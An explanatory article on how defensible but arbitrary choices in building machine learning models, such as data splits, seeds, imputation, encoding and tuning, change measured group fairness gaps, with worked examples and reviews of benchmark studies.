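# How arbitrary design choices in machine learning change a model's fairness

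## What a fairness audit measures and which choices come before it

Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use machine learning models to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan, do well in a job, return to hospital or commit another offense. To build such a model, a developer runs a learning algorithm on records of past cases, which adjusts the model until its predictions fit the known outcomes. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study whether the resulting decisions disadvantage some groups more than others. Their basic tool is the fairness audit, which compares how often groups that differ in a protected attribute, such as race, sex or age, get a favorable decision and how often the system is wrong about them. A group gap is the difference between two groups in one of these rates.

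An audit normally starts with one finished model. The developer made many choices to build it, and neither law nor statistical theory dictates the answer for many of them. Different but equally defensible choices would have produced a different model, perhaps one with the same overall accuracy but a much larger gap between groups.

### One application, from record to decision

A self-employed taxi driver who missed two card payments last year applies for a loan and leaves the income field blank. The pipeline is the whole sequence of steps that turns this application into an approval or a rejection.

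Much of the pipeline is in place before the application arrives. The lender has collected records of old loans that ended in repayment or default, and has chosen which years and branches to include. The developer splits these records into training data, from which the model learns, and test data, which are held back to estimate how the model will do on new people. Often the developer also sets aside validation data to compare candidate models. The developer usually assigns records to these groups at random.

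Many learning algorithms cannot work with an empty cell, so the developer has to decide how to handle the blank income field. The developer can drop every training record with a blank income, fill in the median income of all applicants, fill in the median of self-employed applicants only, or add a column that marks the income as missing. If one group leaves the field blank more often, dropping records removes a larger share of that group from the training data.

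The developer next encodes categories as numbers. They can give "taxi driver" its own column of zeros and ones, group it with other rare jobs, or replace it with a single number, such as the past repayment rate of taxi drivers. The developer also decides whether to enter age as a number or in bands, and which columns to leave out. US credit law forbids lenders from considering race or sex, but a zip code can partly stand in for race.

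Then the developer picks a type of model. Logistic regression adds up weighted columns, a random forest averages many decision trees, and a neural network passes the columns through layers of adjustable weights. Every type has hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the depth of a tree or the learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights). Developers usually try several settings and keep the one with the best accuracy on the validation data. They also choose a random seed, almost always arbitrarily. This number fixes the random parts of training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data.

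The trained model produces a score, such as an estimated 64% chance that the taxi driver repays, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. A lender with a 60% threshold would approve the loan, and one with a 65% threshold would refuse it. If the developer had filled in the driver's income using the incomes of other self-employed people, the score might have been 58%, and both lenders would have refused.

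A design choice is any step in developing a model that has more than one defensible option. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, argue that every decision after the choice of what to predict may lead to a different model of similar accuracy. Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026), in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, point out that developers make most of these decisions well before training starts. Black and colleagues also distinguish arbitrary choices, which people make without thought or without knowing that there was a choice, from random ones, which people deliberately leave to chance. By that standard, leaving a seed at its default value is an arbitrary choice, even though the seed is used to generate random numbers.

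### The measures, from one table of counts

Suppose the lender tests the finished model on 2,800 past borrowers from two groups. All of them received loans, so their outcomes are on file, and the table shows what the model would have decided. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, model approves (true positive) | 1,640 | 156 |
| Repaid, model refuses (false negative) | 360 | 44 |
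| Defaulted, model approves (false positive) | 150 | 20 |
| Defaulted, model refuses (true negative) | 350 | 80 |
| All borrowers | 2,500 | 300 |

The true positive rate is the model's approval rate among people who repaid. The false positive rate is its approval rate among people who defaulted. The selection rate is its approval rate among everyone. All the group measures are calculated from these three rates.

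| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | A: 1,640/2,000; B: 156/200 | 0.82; 0.78 |
| False positive rate | A: 150/500; B: 20/100 | 0.30; 0.20 |
| Selection rate | A: 1,790/2,500; B: 176/300 | 0.716; 0.587 |
| Equal opportunity difference | gap in true positive rate | 0.04 |
| Equalized odds difference | larger of the gaps in true and false positive rate | 0.10 |
| Demographic parity difference | gap in selection rate | 0.129 |
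| Four-fifths ratio | lower selection rate divided by higher | 0.82 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, this model passes on equal opportunity but fails on equalized odds and demographic parity. It also narrowly passes the four-fifths test. The measures disagree because 80% of borrowers repaid in group A and 67% in group B. Even a perfect model, which would approve exactly the people who repay, would have a demographic parity difference of 0.133. It would have no gap in equal opportunity, which compares only people who repaid. Arithmetic cannot settle which measure suits a given decision, because that depends on what the groups owe each other and what the lender owes them.

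The four-fifths ratio comes from 1978 US employment guidelines, which remain in the regulations of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024). If one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group, federal enforcement agencies generally take that as evidence of adverse impact. Under the guidelines, a larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and a smaller one may count if it is both statistically and practically significant. The commission has moved to rescind the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, and the National Law Review reported a projected final action in November 2026. The commission says this action would not affect other agencies' use of the guidelines.

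Whether a model passes can depend on its decisions about very few people. If the model had refused five more applicants in group B, the ratio would have dropped from 0.82 to just under the 0.80 threshold.

### Why equal accuracy leaves room for unequal treatment

The model in the table correctly classifies 79.6% of group A and 78.7% of group B, but it approves 72% of one group and 59% of the other. Accuracy can be nearly equal despite this gap because it counts wrongly refusing a borrower and wrongly approving one as the same mistake.

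The smaller a group is, the less its errors affect overall accuracy. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the test data, and one model has a 10% error rate on it while another has 30%. If the models perform equally well on everyone else, the second model's overall error is higher by 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or one percentage point. If the second model's error rate on the other 95% is slightly more than one point lower, its overall error is no higher than the first's. On a test set of 2,000 people with an error rate near 10%, chance alone gives the overall figure a standard error of about 0.7 points. A developer who tunes for overall accuracy therefore has almost no basis for choosing between the models, even though the second makes three times as many mistakes on the small group.

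### How far chance moves a measured gap

An auditor measures a gap on a finite number of people, and a different draw of people would have given a different figure. This is sampling error. For two separate groups with rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ people, the standard error of the gap is

√( p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂ ).

The true positive rates in the table are computed from 2,000 people who repaid in group A and 200 in group B. The formula gives a standard error for the gap of √(0.82 × 0.18/2,000 + 0.78 × 0.22/200) ≈ 0.031, or about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the measured gap of 4 points runs from about −2 to +10, which includes both no gap and a gap twice the tolerance. Over nine-tenths of the variance comes from the 200 people in group B, so more data on group A would barely narrow the interval. With 800 people who repaid in group B, the standard error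 would fall to 1.7 points.

Real audits often have far less data. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) audits a diabetes dataset in which the true positive rates for two racial groups are based on only 43 and 31 hospital encounters that led to readmission, from 38 and 24 patients. If both rates were near 0.8, the standard error of the gap between them would be above 9 percentage points, even before accounting for repeat patients. When the interval for a verdict contains the pass mark, the study flags the verdict as uncertain because of sampling alone.

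Auditors who ignore this uncertainty can flag random fluctuation as bias and overlook small but real disparities in large groups, as *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes. Earlier work reviewed in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) found that ordinary sampling fluctuation can reverse an audit's conclusion. Confidence intervals show the uncertainty, but a wide interval that includes zero does not show that a model is fair. With a standard error of 3 points, the true gap would have to be between 8 and 9 points for a conventional significance test to detect it four times out of five. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends that auditors report subgroup counts and the smallest detectable effect next to the gaps, and call a gap unresolved when it is too uncertain to certify. For groups too small to test, it suggests other kinds of evidence, such as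 the features the procedure uses and its operators' documented practices.

It is easy to confuse sampling error with the effect of design choices. The 3 points of sampling error describe how far one fixed model's gap might differ among other borrowers from the same population. When a developer tries two seeds and tests both models on the same 2,800 people, the difference between the two gaps is exact for those people, and chance in who ended up in the test set affects both models alike. Sampling error matters again when the developer asks whether the difference would be as large for next year's applicants.

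### Many models, about equally good

Statisticians have long known that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four people give different accounts of the same incident. His simplest example is a regression that may use five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and generally many of them come within 1% of the lowest error but differ in which variables appear to matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random initial weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

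The Rashomon set makes the idea exact. Take a class of models, for example all decision trees of a certain depth, and a loss L that measures how badly a model f predicts. If L* is the lowest loss in the class and ε a small tolerance, the set contains every model f in the class with

L(f) ≤ (1 + ε) L*.

Breiman's 1% corresponds to ε = 0.01. Other papers add the tolerance instead of multiplying by it, so that L(f) ≤ L* + ε. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives 1–3% as a typical drop in accuracy. If the best model errs on 20% of people and ε = 0.01, the multiplied version admits models that err on up to 20.2%, and the added version up to 21%.

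The set of models whose loss falls within the tolerance also depends on the model class. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) allows the class to be a single type of model or a mixture of several. A change in data cleaning fits the definition less well because it alters the records used to compute the loss. Researchers usually can't list the whole set. According to Heilmann and colleagues, the most common approach is to retrain from different random starting points and keep the models within the tolerance, which finds only the models that reseeding happens to reach. A multiverse analysis, which runs every combination of a list of defensible choices, covers more of the pipeline.

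Model multiplicity means that many models can have about equal overall performance but differ in other respects, including fairness. Predictive multiplicity occurs when such models give the same person different predictions. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) illustrates this with 100 points in four equal clusters, arranged so that no straight line can separate the positives from the negatives. A linear model can classify at most three clusters correctly, and four different models do so, each misclassifying a different cluster. Any two of them give different predictions for 50 points, and the prediction for every point depends on which of the four models the developer happens to pick.

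Accuracy limits how much two models can disagree. With yes-or-no predictions, they can differ about a person only if one of them is wrong, so the share of people on whom they differ cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. In the toy example, each model is wrong about 25% of people, and the two disagree about 50%, the maximum possible. Marx and colleagues then searched for disagreement in the COMPAS data, records of criminal defendants that researchers use to study the prediction of reoffending. They found a linear model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but contradicted it for over 17% of people. Across all the competing models, the choice of model affected the predictions for 44% of people.

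Multiplicity can persist or even grow as models improve. Black and colleagues show that models must converge as they approach the best possible predictor, but argue that real models are still far from it. More complex models are often more accurate but also more sensitive to small changes in training, which increases multiplicity.

Group measures can stay the same even when decisions about individuals change. Suppose a second model approved 20 of the 44 group B borrowers in the table above whom the first model wrongly refused, and refused 20 of the 156 whom the first model rightly approved. Every count in the table would be unchanged, but 40 people would get the opposite decision. Researchers measure the stability of individual decisions with self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same learning process agree about a given person.

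Multiplicity can benefit developers because, when many models are about equally accurate, they can look for one with a smaller gap between groups and may give up little or no accuracy. US discrimination law may require some firms to do so. The size of the potential improvement depends on the data. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) frames it as how much a deliberate search of the Rashomon set reduces disparity compared with picking a model from the set without regard to fairness.

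When several models are equally accurate, the choice of any one of them is harder to defend. A lender that refuses the taxi driver a loan can't say that accuracy required it if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. Black and colleagues call this a crisis of justifiability. But the legal scholar Pauline Kim, whose work they discuss, argues that nobody is entitled to have one particular model chosen over an equally accurate alternative. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrariness is wrong only when many institutions use the same algorithm and it excludes the same person from all of them. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a survey, makes a similar argument about hiring, where a rejected applicant can try other firms, but describes arbitrariness as a serious problem where people have no equivalent opportunity.

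Some researchers prefer to remove the disagreement between models. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) correct pairs of good models where they conflict, using held-out data to judge which model is doing worse. They report much less disagreement at competitive accuracy. This method alone cannot repair a bias that all the models share, because they already agree on those cases.

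## Comparing fairness methods: the effect of data splits, data formats and tuning

Researchers have developed many methods to reduce gaps between groups. Pre-processing methods change the training data, in-training methods add a penalty or limit on unfairness to the learning algorithm, and post-processing methods adjust the trained model's scores or decisions. To find out which method works best, researchers have to make design choices, such as which records to train on, how to encode race and how thoroughly to tune each method. In 2019 two research teams disagreed about how much such choices had distorted the results.

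### Ten random splits

*A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) introduced an open benchmark and used it to compare four fairness methods, with four ordinary learning algorithms as baselines. Feldman's pre-processing method shifts the values in each column until the column has the same distribution in every group, and an ordinary learning algorithm then trains on the changed data. The other three methods change the learning itself. Kamishima's adds a fairness penalty to logistic regression, and Zafar's maximizes accuracy under a limit on how strongly outcomes may vary with the protected attribute. Calders and Verwer's trains a separate simple probability model for each group and adjusts the two models until the selection rates are close.

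The comparison used five datasets. Adult has records on 32,561 people from 1994 US census data, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. German Credit has records on 1,000 people, each labelled a good or bad credit risk. Ricci contains the promotion exam results of 118 firefighters, from a discrimination case before the US Supreme Court. The last two datasets come from the COMPAS records. One covers 6,167 people and is used to predict any new arrest, and the other covers 4,010 people and is used to predict an arrest for a violent crime.

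The methods accept different inputs, so Friedler and colleagues prepared each dataset in several formats. One keeps categories as they are, and another gives every category its own column of zeros and ones. A third also reduces the protected attribute to two values, such as white and not white. A support vector machine (a model that looks for the widest margin between two classes) trained on Feldman's repaired data was consistently more accurate with the two-value format. They suspect that the repair preserves more information when the groups are larger. Fairness differed less between formats than accuracy did.

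Random splits had a larger effect on fairness. The team divided each dataset ten times into two-thirds training and one-third test data, and ran every method on every split. Their main fairness measure was a ratio of selection rates, as in the four-fifths test. They reported "tremendous variation" between splits, even within a single method. On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, Zafar's method may have offered the best balance of accuracy and fairness, but its ratio varied so much that they hesitated to prefer it. No method was both fairest and most accurate on all five datasets. They advised researchers to report results over a moderate number of random splits and for more than one plausible way of preparing the data.

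### The reply: leakage and untuned baselines

*FairPrep* (Schelter, He and colleagues, 2019) reports several faults in the benchmark's code. The most serious was leakage, which occurs when information from the test data influences a model before the test. To tune the fairness methods, Friedler's team scored every candidate setting on the test set and kept the best one. Feldman's method alone had 21 settings. Some settings do well on a particular test set by luck, so the chosen setting's score overstates how well it would do on new people. Choosing the setting on validation data avoids this. The code also handled missing values before splitting the data. This would have leaked information if the team had filled the gaps with averages over all records, but they deleted incomplete records instead.

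Leakage makes methods look better than they are, but it does not obviously explain why results vary between splits. Schelter and colleagues pointed to the baselines to explain that variation. Friedler's team had tuned the fairness methods but left the ordinary models underneath at their default settings, which may not fit the data well. They had also left numeric columns on their original scales, which can cause problems for algorithms that expect columns of similar size. They had dropped every incomplete record, including 2,399 in Adult, where the country of origin is missing four times as often for non-white people as for white people.

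Schelter's team then ran 1,344 trials on German Credit to test the effect of tuning. They used 16 random seeds to split the records into 70% training, 10% validation and 20% test data. They trained logistic regression and decision trees, once with default settings and once with a search over 12 settings for the regression and 72 for the trees. They combined these models with Feldman's repair at two strengths, with reweighing (which gives some training records more weight than others) and with two post-processing methods. With default settings, the results varied about as much as in the earlier benchmark. In many combinations, tuning raised accuracy and made the fairness results vary less. For example, it reduced the variation in the ratio of selection rates for both kinds of model after repair or reweighing.

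Another 216 runs, on the firefighter data, tested the effect of scaling numeric columns. Without scaling, logistic regression often got fewer than half of the cases right. Decision trees did equally well with or without scaling. In 530 runs on Adult, keeping the incomplete records and filling in their missing values did not significantly change the ratio of selection rates.

In their abstract, Schelter and colleagues call the earlier variability "often an artifact" of a lack of tuning, but in the results section they write only that it "might be" one. They could not reproduce the earlier results directly because the benchmark's code did not fix the random seeds for its data splits.

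### How much of the first finding survives

The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the tuning experiment used one small dataset and only one of the four methods in the original benchmark. The other three methods, including Zafar's, have no separate baseline model, so an untuned baseline cannot explain why Zafar's method varied so much on the Adult dataset.

Tuning also cannot remove sampling error. A new random split changes both the training data and the test data used to measure the gap, and neither team separated the two effects. Suppose a German Credit test set has 60 people from one group and 140 from the other, and the model approves about three-quarters of each. The measured gap in selection rates would typically vary by about 6 percentage points between test sets, even if the model never changed.

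Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) support parts of both positions in *Different Horses for Different Courses*. They found that the fairness that several methods achieve varies significantly, and that the whole pipeline influences fairness scores. But most methods performed comparably once each had its own hyperparameter search. The variability that Friedler's team found is therefore real, though smaller for well-tuned models, and a ranking of methods may largely reflect how carefully each was tuned.

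Jones, Hickey and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms*, raised a different objection: Friedler's team had ignored the choice of decision threshold. The authors, who worked at the credit bureau Experian, compared 28 pipelines and tuned the baselines too. They averaged each measure m over all thresholds τ and all strengths λ of the fairness method:

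K_m = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ m(λ, τ) dτ dλ.

They then combined the average for predictive performance, K_p, with the average for fairness, K_f, in the score 2K_pK_f / (K_p + K_f), which is high only if both are high. They found that fairness methods can reduce gaps without a material loss of predictive power, but that how well the methods perform depends on the dataset. The score removes the arbitrary choice of a threshold from the comparison, but it counts thresholds that no lender would use, so a lender with a fixed threshold still has to test the methods at that threshold.

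### Choices inside the benchmark datasets

Both teams took the datasets as given, but other people's design choices had already shaped them. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker extracted Adult from census data and donated it to a public repository in 1996. More than 300 fairness papers had used it by 2021. That year, Ding, Hardt and colleagues examined its $50,000 income cut-off in *Retiring Adult*. The median US income in 1994 was $26,000. About 24% of people earned more than $50,000, but only 12% of Black people and 11% of women did.

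This makes the groups that usually fare worst look easy to classify. A logistic regression model correctly classified 85% of people overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. But a model that predicted a low income for every woman would be right for about 89% of them.

Ding and colleagues traced the original survey and rebuilt a close match to Adult, with exact incomes for 49,531 people. They varied the income cut-off from $6,000 to $70,000 and retrained the models. Both accuracy and the group gaps changed substantially. Equalizing selection rates (demographic parity) reduced accuracy much more with a cut-off near $25,000 than with one near the standard $50,000, so a researcher who used only the standard cut-off would have underestimated the loss. With one method that equalizes selection rates during training, the gap in true positive rates grew steadily as the cut-off rose. The team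 released new census datasets, called Folktables, that cover five prediction tasks and offer other income cut-offs.

Researchers also make choices when they prepare a dataset for an experiment. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined 280 uses of datasets in 142 publications. The COMPAS dataset has six racial categories. Of the 59 publications that explained how they handled race in COMPAS, 38 discarded some groups, 20 merged groups and one kept the data unchanged. 53 of the 59 ended up with only two groups. Only the publication that kept the data unchanged had Asian and Native American defendants as separate groups, so audits in the other 58 could not have detected a gap for either group.

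Readers often can't tell what the researchers did. For half of the 262 prediction experiments, Simson and colleagues could not establish which columns the model used or had to guess. They found source code for only 39% of the 280 dataset uses. They also report that 10 of 22 publications on German Credit derived people's sex from a column that doesn't contain enough information to identify it. Friedler's team also derived sex from this dataset, and Schelter's team listed sex as its protected attribute. Both teams' results can still show that measured gaps are unstable, but they can't show how the models treated men and women.

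Simson and colleagues measured the effect of such choices on Bank, a dataset on telephone marketing by a Portuguese bank. Nine publications had prepared it in seven ways, which differed in the version of the data, the protected attribute or the age bands. The researchers trained 13 models on each preparation and ranked them by predictive performance and by fairness, measured as the gap in true positive rates. They then compared the rankings across preparations with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.747 for performance and 0.04 for fairness, so the fairness ranking under one preparation was almost no help in predicting the ranking under another.

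Some of this disagreement is expected, because a model that treats age groups alike may not treat married and single people alike. The gap in true positive rates is also noisy, because it is calculated only from the customers who accepted the bank's offer. Rankings by selection rates, which use everyone in the test set, were more stable. When the team reran the methods from Friedler's benchmark on the seven preparations, the fairness rankings were again unstable.

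### What standard preparation changes

In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) tried to remove these differences by preparing every dataset in the same way. They note that earlier papers report accuracies for Adult that differ by up to 17 percentage points. Their benchmark puts numeric columns on a common scale, gives each category its own column and splits the data with recorded seeds. They ran 45,079 experiments, mostly on in-training methods. The table shows some of their results for a model with no fairness method, as the mean and standard deviation over ten runs with different splits and training seeds.

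| Dataset | Records | Protected attribute | Accuracy (%) | Demographic parity difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | Age | 75.2 ± 2.2 | 12.2 ± 6.0 |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | Race | 67.1 ± 1.1 | 16.8 ± 3.5 |
| Bank | 41,188 | Age | 91.2 ± 0.6 | 10.9 ± 4.3 |
| Adult | 45,222 | Gender | 85.4 ± 0.3 | 16.7 ± 0.7 |
| Folktables income | 195,665 | Gender | 82.3 ± 0.1 | 9.1 ± 0.3 |
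| KDD Census | 292,550 | Gender | 94.9 ± 0.5 | 3.6 ± 1.6 |

Even with standard preparation, the gap varies more than accuracy on every dataset in the table. It varies most on German Credit, the dataset from the tuning experiment. Bank is nearly as large as Adult, but its smaller age group has fewer than 1,100 people, and its gap varies six times as much as Adult's.

Sampling error explains only part of the variation. KDD Census, another census income dataset, has almost 300,000 records, with similar numbers of men and women. Even if the test set held only a tenth of the records, sampling error would move the gap by about 0.25 points, far less than the 1.6 points in the table. Most of that variation must come from differences between the trained models, which supports the original finding that fairness is sensitive to the training data or to other sources of randomness in training.

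Han and colleagues advise against using German Credit, Bank or KDD Census to test fairness methods, because the fairness gaps in these datasets are too small or too unstable. Among the methods they compared, one that penalizes statistical dependence between predictions and the protected attribute had the best overall trade-off, though it did less well on images.

Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, extended standard preparation to 44 datasets in the FairGround collection. By default, their software fills numeric gaps with the median, marks missing categories with a placeholder and merges the rarest categories when a column has more than 200. They tested seven fairness methods and a plain logistic regression on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, with five splits and seeds each, or 5,440 models in total. Many of the methods' effects on accuracy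 or fairness were no larger than 0.01. Some methods tended to rank well, but none was consistently best. How well a method worked depended partly on how easily the other columns could predict the protected attribute. A later paper, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), tests one method in eight evaluations and loads the data for three of them through FairGround.

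Preparing data in a standard way makes results comparable, but it does not show what results another reasonable preparation would have produced. *ABCFair* (2024) instead tests ten methods with three formats of the protected attributes and seven definitions of fairness. The FairGround team describe their defaults as transparent starting points that users can change. For the 5,440 models, they reduced each protected attribute to two groups, a majority and a minority, because some of the methods accept only two. Three of the team had criticized that practice a year earlier in their study of COMPAS.

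## Cleaning and encoding the data

FairGround fills missing numeric values with the median by default, but other methods of cleaning records are also defensible. Many companies automate cleaning because their systems collect new data and retrain as often as every night, which leaves no time for people to check the records. Guha, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested how such cleaning affects gaps between groups in *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*.

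### Three kinds of error and their repair

The team used five datasets: Adult, German Credit, a Folktables dataset on income in California, 150,000 borrowers' records from an online prediction contest, and measurements of 70,000 patients from a heart disease study. They looked for missing values, outliers (values far from the others in their column) and labels they suspected were wrong, such as "defaulted" for a borrower who probably repaid.

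| Error | How the software finds it | How it repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing value | The cell is empty | Numbers: the column's mean, median or most common value. Categories: the most common category or a placeholder |
| Outlier | The value is more than 3 standard deviations from the mean; or it lies more than 1.5 times the interquartile range outside the middle half of the column; or the record is among the 1% that random splits of the data isolate most easily | The column's mean, median or most common value |
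| Suspected wrong label | The program cleanlab compares the label with a logistic regression's estimate | The opposite label |

The outlier rules can flag correct values. If the middle half of applicants earn between $30,000 and $60,000, the interquartile rule flags every income above $105,000, and the repair may replace those incomes with the average. In a column where more than three-quarters of the values are zero, the rule flags every nonzero value.

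Guha and colleagues first checked whether disadvantaged groups had more errors in their data. These groups had more missing values in four of six combinations of dataset and protected attribute. Which group had more outliers depended on the detection rule, and cleanlab usually flagged a larger share of the privileged group's labels as possibly wrong. Some rules flagged up to 51% of a group, which suggests many false alarms. The team also suspects that the rules miss errors typical of disadvantaged groups.

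To measure the effect of the repairs, they trained logistic regression, boosted decision trees and nearest-neighbor models, which predict a person's outcome from the most similar past cases. For each configuration (a combination of dataset, model type, error and repair), they sampled up to 15,000 records, split them into training and test data and trained five models with different seeds. They did this 20 times, which gave 100 models per configuration and 26,400 in all. They then used paired t-tests to compare the 100 scores with those of models trained without the repair, with a stricter cutoff to allow for the large number of tests.

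For outliers and labels, "without the repair" means that the team left the data unchanged. They could not do that with missing values, so for that baseline they dropped incomplete records from the training data and filled the gaps in the test data with the mean or a placeholder. The results for missing values therefore compare dropping incomplete training records with filling in their gaps.

### How often the repairs helped or hurt

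The team measured equal opportunity and predictive parity. Predictive parity compares precision between groups, which for a lender is the share of approved applicants who repay. The table shows the percentage of configurations in which a repair made each measure significantly worse or better. In the rest, the change was not significant. The intersectional rows compare people privileged on two attributes with people disadvantaged on both, such as white men with Black women, and leave out everyone else.

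| Repair and groups | Configurations | Accuracy: worse / better | Equal opportunity: worse / better | Predictive parity: worse / better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values, one attribute | 108 | 13.0 / 43.5 | 37.0 / 14.8 | 22.2 / 30.6 |
| Missing values, intersectional | 54 | 7.4 / 50.0 | 22.2 / 27.8 | 5.6 / 51.9 |
| Outliers, one attribute | 189 | 47.6 / 22.2 | 48.7 / 3.7 | 23.8 / 14.8 |
| Outliers, intersectional | 108 | 48.1 / 23.1 | 33.3 / 0.9 | 16.7 / 21.3 |
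| Labels, one attribute | 21 | 23.8 / 61.9 | 4.8 / 81.0 | 47.6 / 33.3 |
| Labels, intersectional | 12 | 25.0 / 66.7 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 66.7 / 33.3 |

Filling missing values rarely reduced accuracy. It worsened equal opportunity in 37.0% of configurations and improved it in 14.8%, but predictive parity improved more often than it worsened. For intersectional groups, both measures improved more often than they worsened, though the difference was small for equal opportunity, which improved in 15 configurations and worsened in 12.

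Guha and colleagues conclude that automated cleaning is more likely to worsen fairness than to improve it. For single attributes, with both measures combined, fairness got worse in 212 of 636 comparisons and better in 108. Most of that difference comes from outlier repair, and without it fairness got worse in 75 comparisons and better in 73. Outlier repair also reduced accuracy in almost half of its configurations, so a developer who checked accuracy would often have rejected it anyway.

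The table counts the directions of the changes but doesn't give their sizes. With 100 paired runs, even a small change can be statistically significant. The configurations also overlap heavily. The 21 for label repair combine only seven dataset-attribute pairs with three model types, so one pair can move a percentage by 14 points.

The effect on fairness depended on the choice of repair. Of 40 cases, each a combination of dataset, attribute, error type and fairness measure, 37 had at least one repair that did not worsen fairness, 23 had at least one that improved it, and 17 had at least one that improved both fairness and accuracy. Filling in missing categories with a placeholder improved fairness in 27 configurations, while using the most common category improved it in 22. In the California data, a blank occupation often means that the question does not apply, for example because the person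 is under 18. A placeholder preserves that information, while the most common category assigns the person an occupation.

### Why two fairness measures can move in opposite directions

The invented lender from the first section shows how a repair can narrow one gap and widen another. Its model approves 1,790 people in group A, of whom 1,640 repay, a precision of 91.6%. In group B it approves 176 people, of whom 156 repay, a precision of 88.6%. The groups differ by 3.0 points in precision and 4 points in true positive rate.

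Suppose that after a repair the model rejects 16 more people in group B, eight who would have repaid and eight who would have defaulted. It now approves 160 people, and 148 of them repay.

| Group B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 156/176 = 88.6% | 148/160 = 92.5% |
| Gap in precision with group A | 3.0 points | 0.9 points |
| True positive rate | 156/200 = 78% | 148/200 = 74% |
| Gap in true positive rate with group A | 4 points | 8 points |

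Predictive parity improves and equal opportunity worsens. Accuracy stays the same because the model corrects eight old mistakes and makes eight new ones. A bank that wants its loans repaid cares more about precision, while an applicant who would repay cares more about the true positive rate. Reversing the example gives the usual pattern for label repair, in which equal opportunity improves and predictive parity worsens.

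Guha and colleagues interpret the pattern for missing values to mean that the model selects both groups at similar rates but rejects more of the deserving people in the disadvantaged group. Only the second claim follows from their measures. In the example, predictive parity improves even though group B's selection rate falls from 59% to 53%, further below group A's 72%.

### What a filled-in value does to a group

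Filling in missing values is called imputation. Suppose a lender has 100 training records, 80 from group A with an average income of $50,000 and 20 from group B with an average of $30,000. Ten people in group B left the income field blank, and their incomes are typical of their group. The mean of the 90 known incomes is about $47,800.

| What the developer does with the ten blanks | Group B's average income in the data | Group B's share of records |
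|---|---|---|
| Nothing is missing (the truth) | $30,000 | 20% |
| Drops the records | $30,000 | 11% |
| Fills in the overall mean | $38,900 | 20% |
| Fills in group B's mean | $30,000 | 20% |

Filling in the overall mean moves group B's average income towards the majority's and hides almost half of the income gap. The ten people are now recorded as earning $47,800 but repay like people who earn $30,000. The model may approve some of them by mistake, and it may also underestimate how much income matters. Since all ten get the same number, the model can no longer use income to tell the stronger applicants among them from the weaker ones. Using the group's own mean corrects the average, but the ten still share one number, and the lender has to use the protected attribute.

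*Fairness without Imputation* (2021) analyzes the same problem mathematically. How much better mean imputation works for one group than another depends partly on the difference between their averages and the difference in how much their values vary. The paper also proves that no single imputation method makes models fair for every prediction task.

The reason a value is missing also matters. *Still More Shades of Null* (Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the standard categories with job applications that lack a salary. Blanks caused by clerical errors are unrelated to the applicant. If people with less experience leave the field blank more often, the developer can use experience to estimate the salary better. If people with low salaries hide them in the hope of a higher offer, the blank depends on the missing number itself, and an estimate from the reported salaries will be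 too high. Khan's team, which includes two of Guha's co-authors, compared 15 imputation methods in 29,736 pipelines. These covered all three situations, mixtures of them, and cases where the cause of the blanks changed between training and use. No method was best in every situation. Making the filled-in values equally accurate for each group did not reliably make the model's decisions fairer.

### The dispute over dropping incomplete records

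Researchers disagree about whether filling in missing values is fairer than dropping incomplete records. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) found that records with missing values seemed fairer than the rest. Khan and colleagues object that only a model's decisions can be fair or unfair, but they take the result as evidence that dropping such records can make a model less fair.

By contrast, *Auditing the Imputation Effect on Fairness of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education* (2021) reports that filling in missing values in student records made predictions more accurate but widened the fairness gaps for Black and Hispanic students. The choice of imputation method made little difference. The paper links the wider gaps to the additional minority students whose records imputation keeps in the data, so dropping those records may have hidden a gap that already existed.

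Guha's comparison avoids this problem because the baseline and the repaired pipeline make predictions for the same test records. Filling in missing values still worsened equal opportunity more than twice as often as it improved it. Schelter's team had found no significant effect on the ratio of selection rates in their runs on the Adult dataset. The results differ in dataset, fairness measure and share of incomplete records, so none of them supports a general rule for or against dropping those records.

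### Without an error-free copy

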